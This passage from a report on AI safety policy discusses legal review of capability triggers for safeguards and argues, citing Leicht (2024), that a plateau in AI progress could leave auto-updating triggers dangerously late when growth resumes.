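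If governments turn triggers into law, judges will have to assess them too. Teichman and Zamir fear that courts may strike down early measures as disproportionate because the threat still looks negligible when the case is heard. They ask judges to consider that strict early action may restrict people less than a gradual response that fails. Courts can also reject vague rules. Haasnoot and colleagues cite American water plans that courts rejected because the agencies had not specified how they would meet their legal duties. A regulator with a written forecast, a range and a stated lead time would have evidence to present in both kinds of case.

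### If progress pauses

A commitment may also have to survive a plateau in AI progress. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, argues that a plateau would be a dangerous time for safety policy because politicians would relax, companies would press for fewer rules to restart growth, and people would remember earlier warnings as false alarms.

Meanwhile, the conditions for faster growth could build up. Computing power would probably keep getting cheaper, because many other industries need it, and more people would get used to relying on AI. When a new method arrived, developers could apply all the cheaper computing power at once, and the public could adopt the results quickly. Leicht asks readers to imagine how fast language models would have improved if computing had been a hundred times more cost-efficient when they were invented. The new method might also bring dangers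 that existing safeguards would not cover.

No such plateau has followed. Models have improved faster since Leicht wrote in August 2024, so the argument remains untested for the current generation of AI. But it reveals a flaw in any trigger that updates automatically. Suppose progress slows until the measured doubling time is 24 months. With 9 months of test gap and lead time, and leaving aside the elicitation gap, the formula gives a margin of only 1.3, and the trigger rises to 77 out of 100. If growth then returns to a doubling every 4 months, the ability reaches the danger level 1.5 months after passing the trigger, and the safeguard could be 7.5 months late.

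A company can guard against this by basing its margin on the fastest sustained growth of the past several years, even when current growth is slow. If the plateau is permanent, some safeguards will have arrived earlier than necessary. Leicht advises making fewer confident predictions and giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field through quiet periods. Keeping the tests running on schedule would take few resources during a plateau, and the results would be among the first signs that it had ended.
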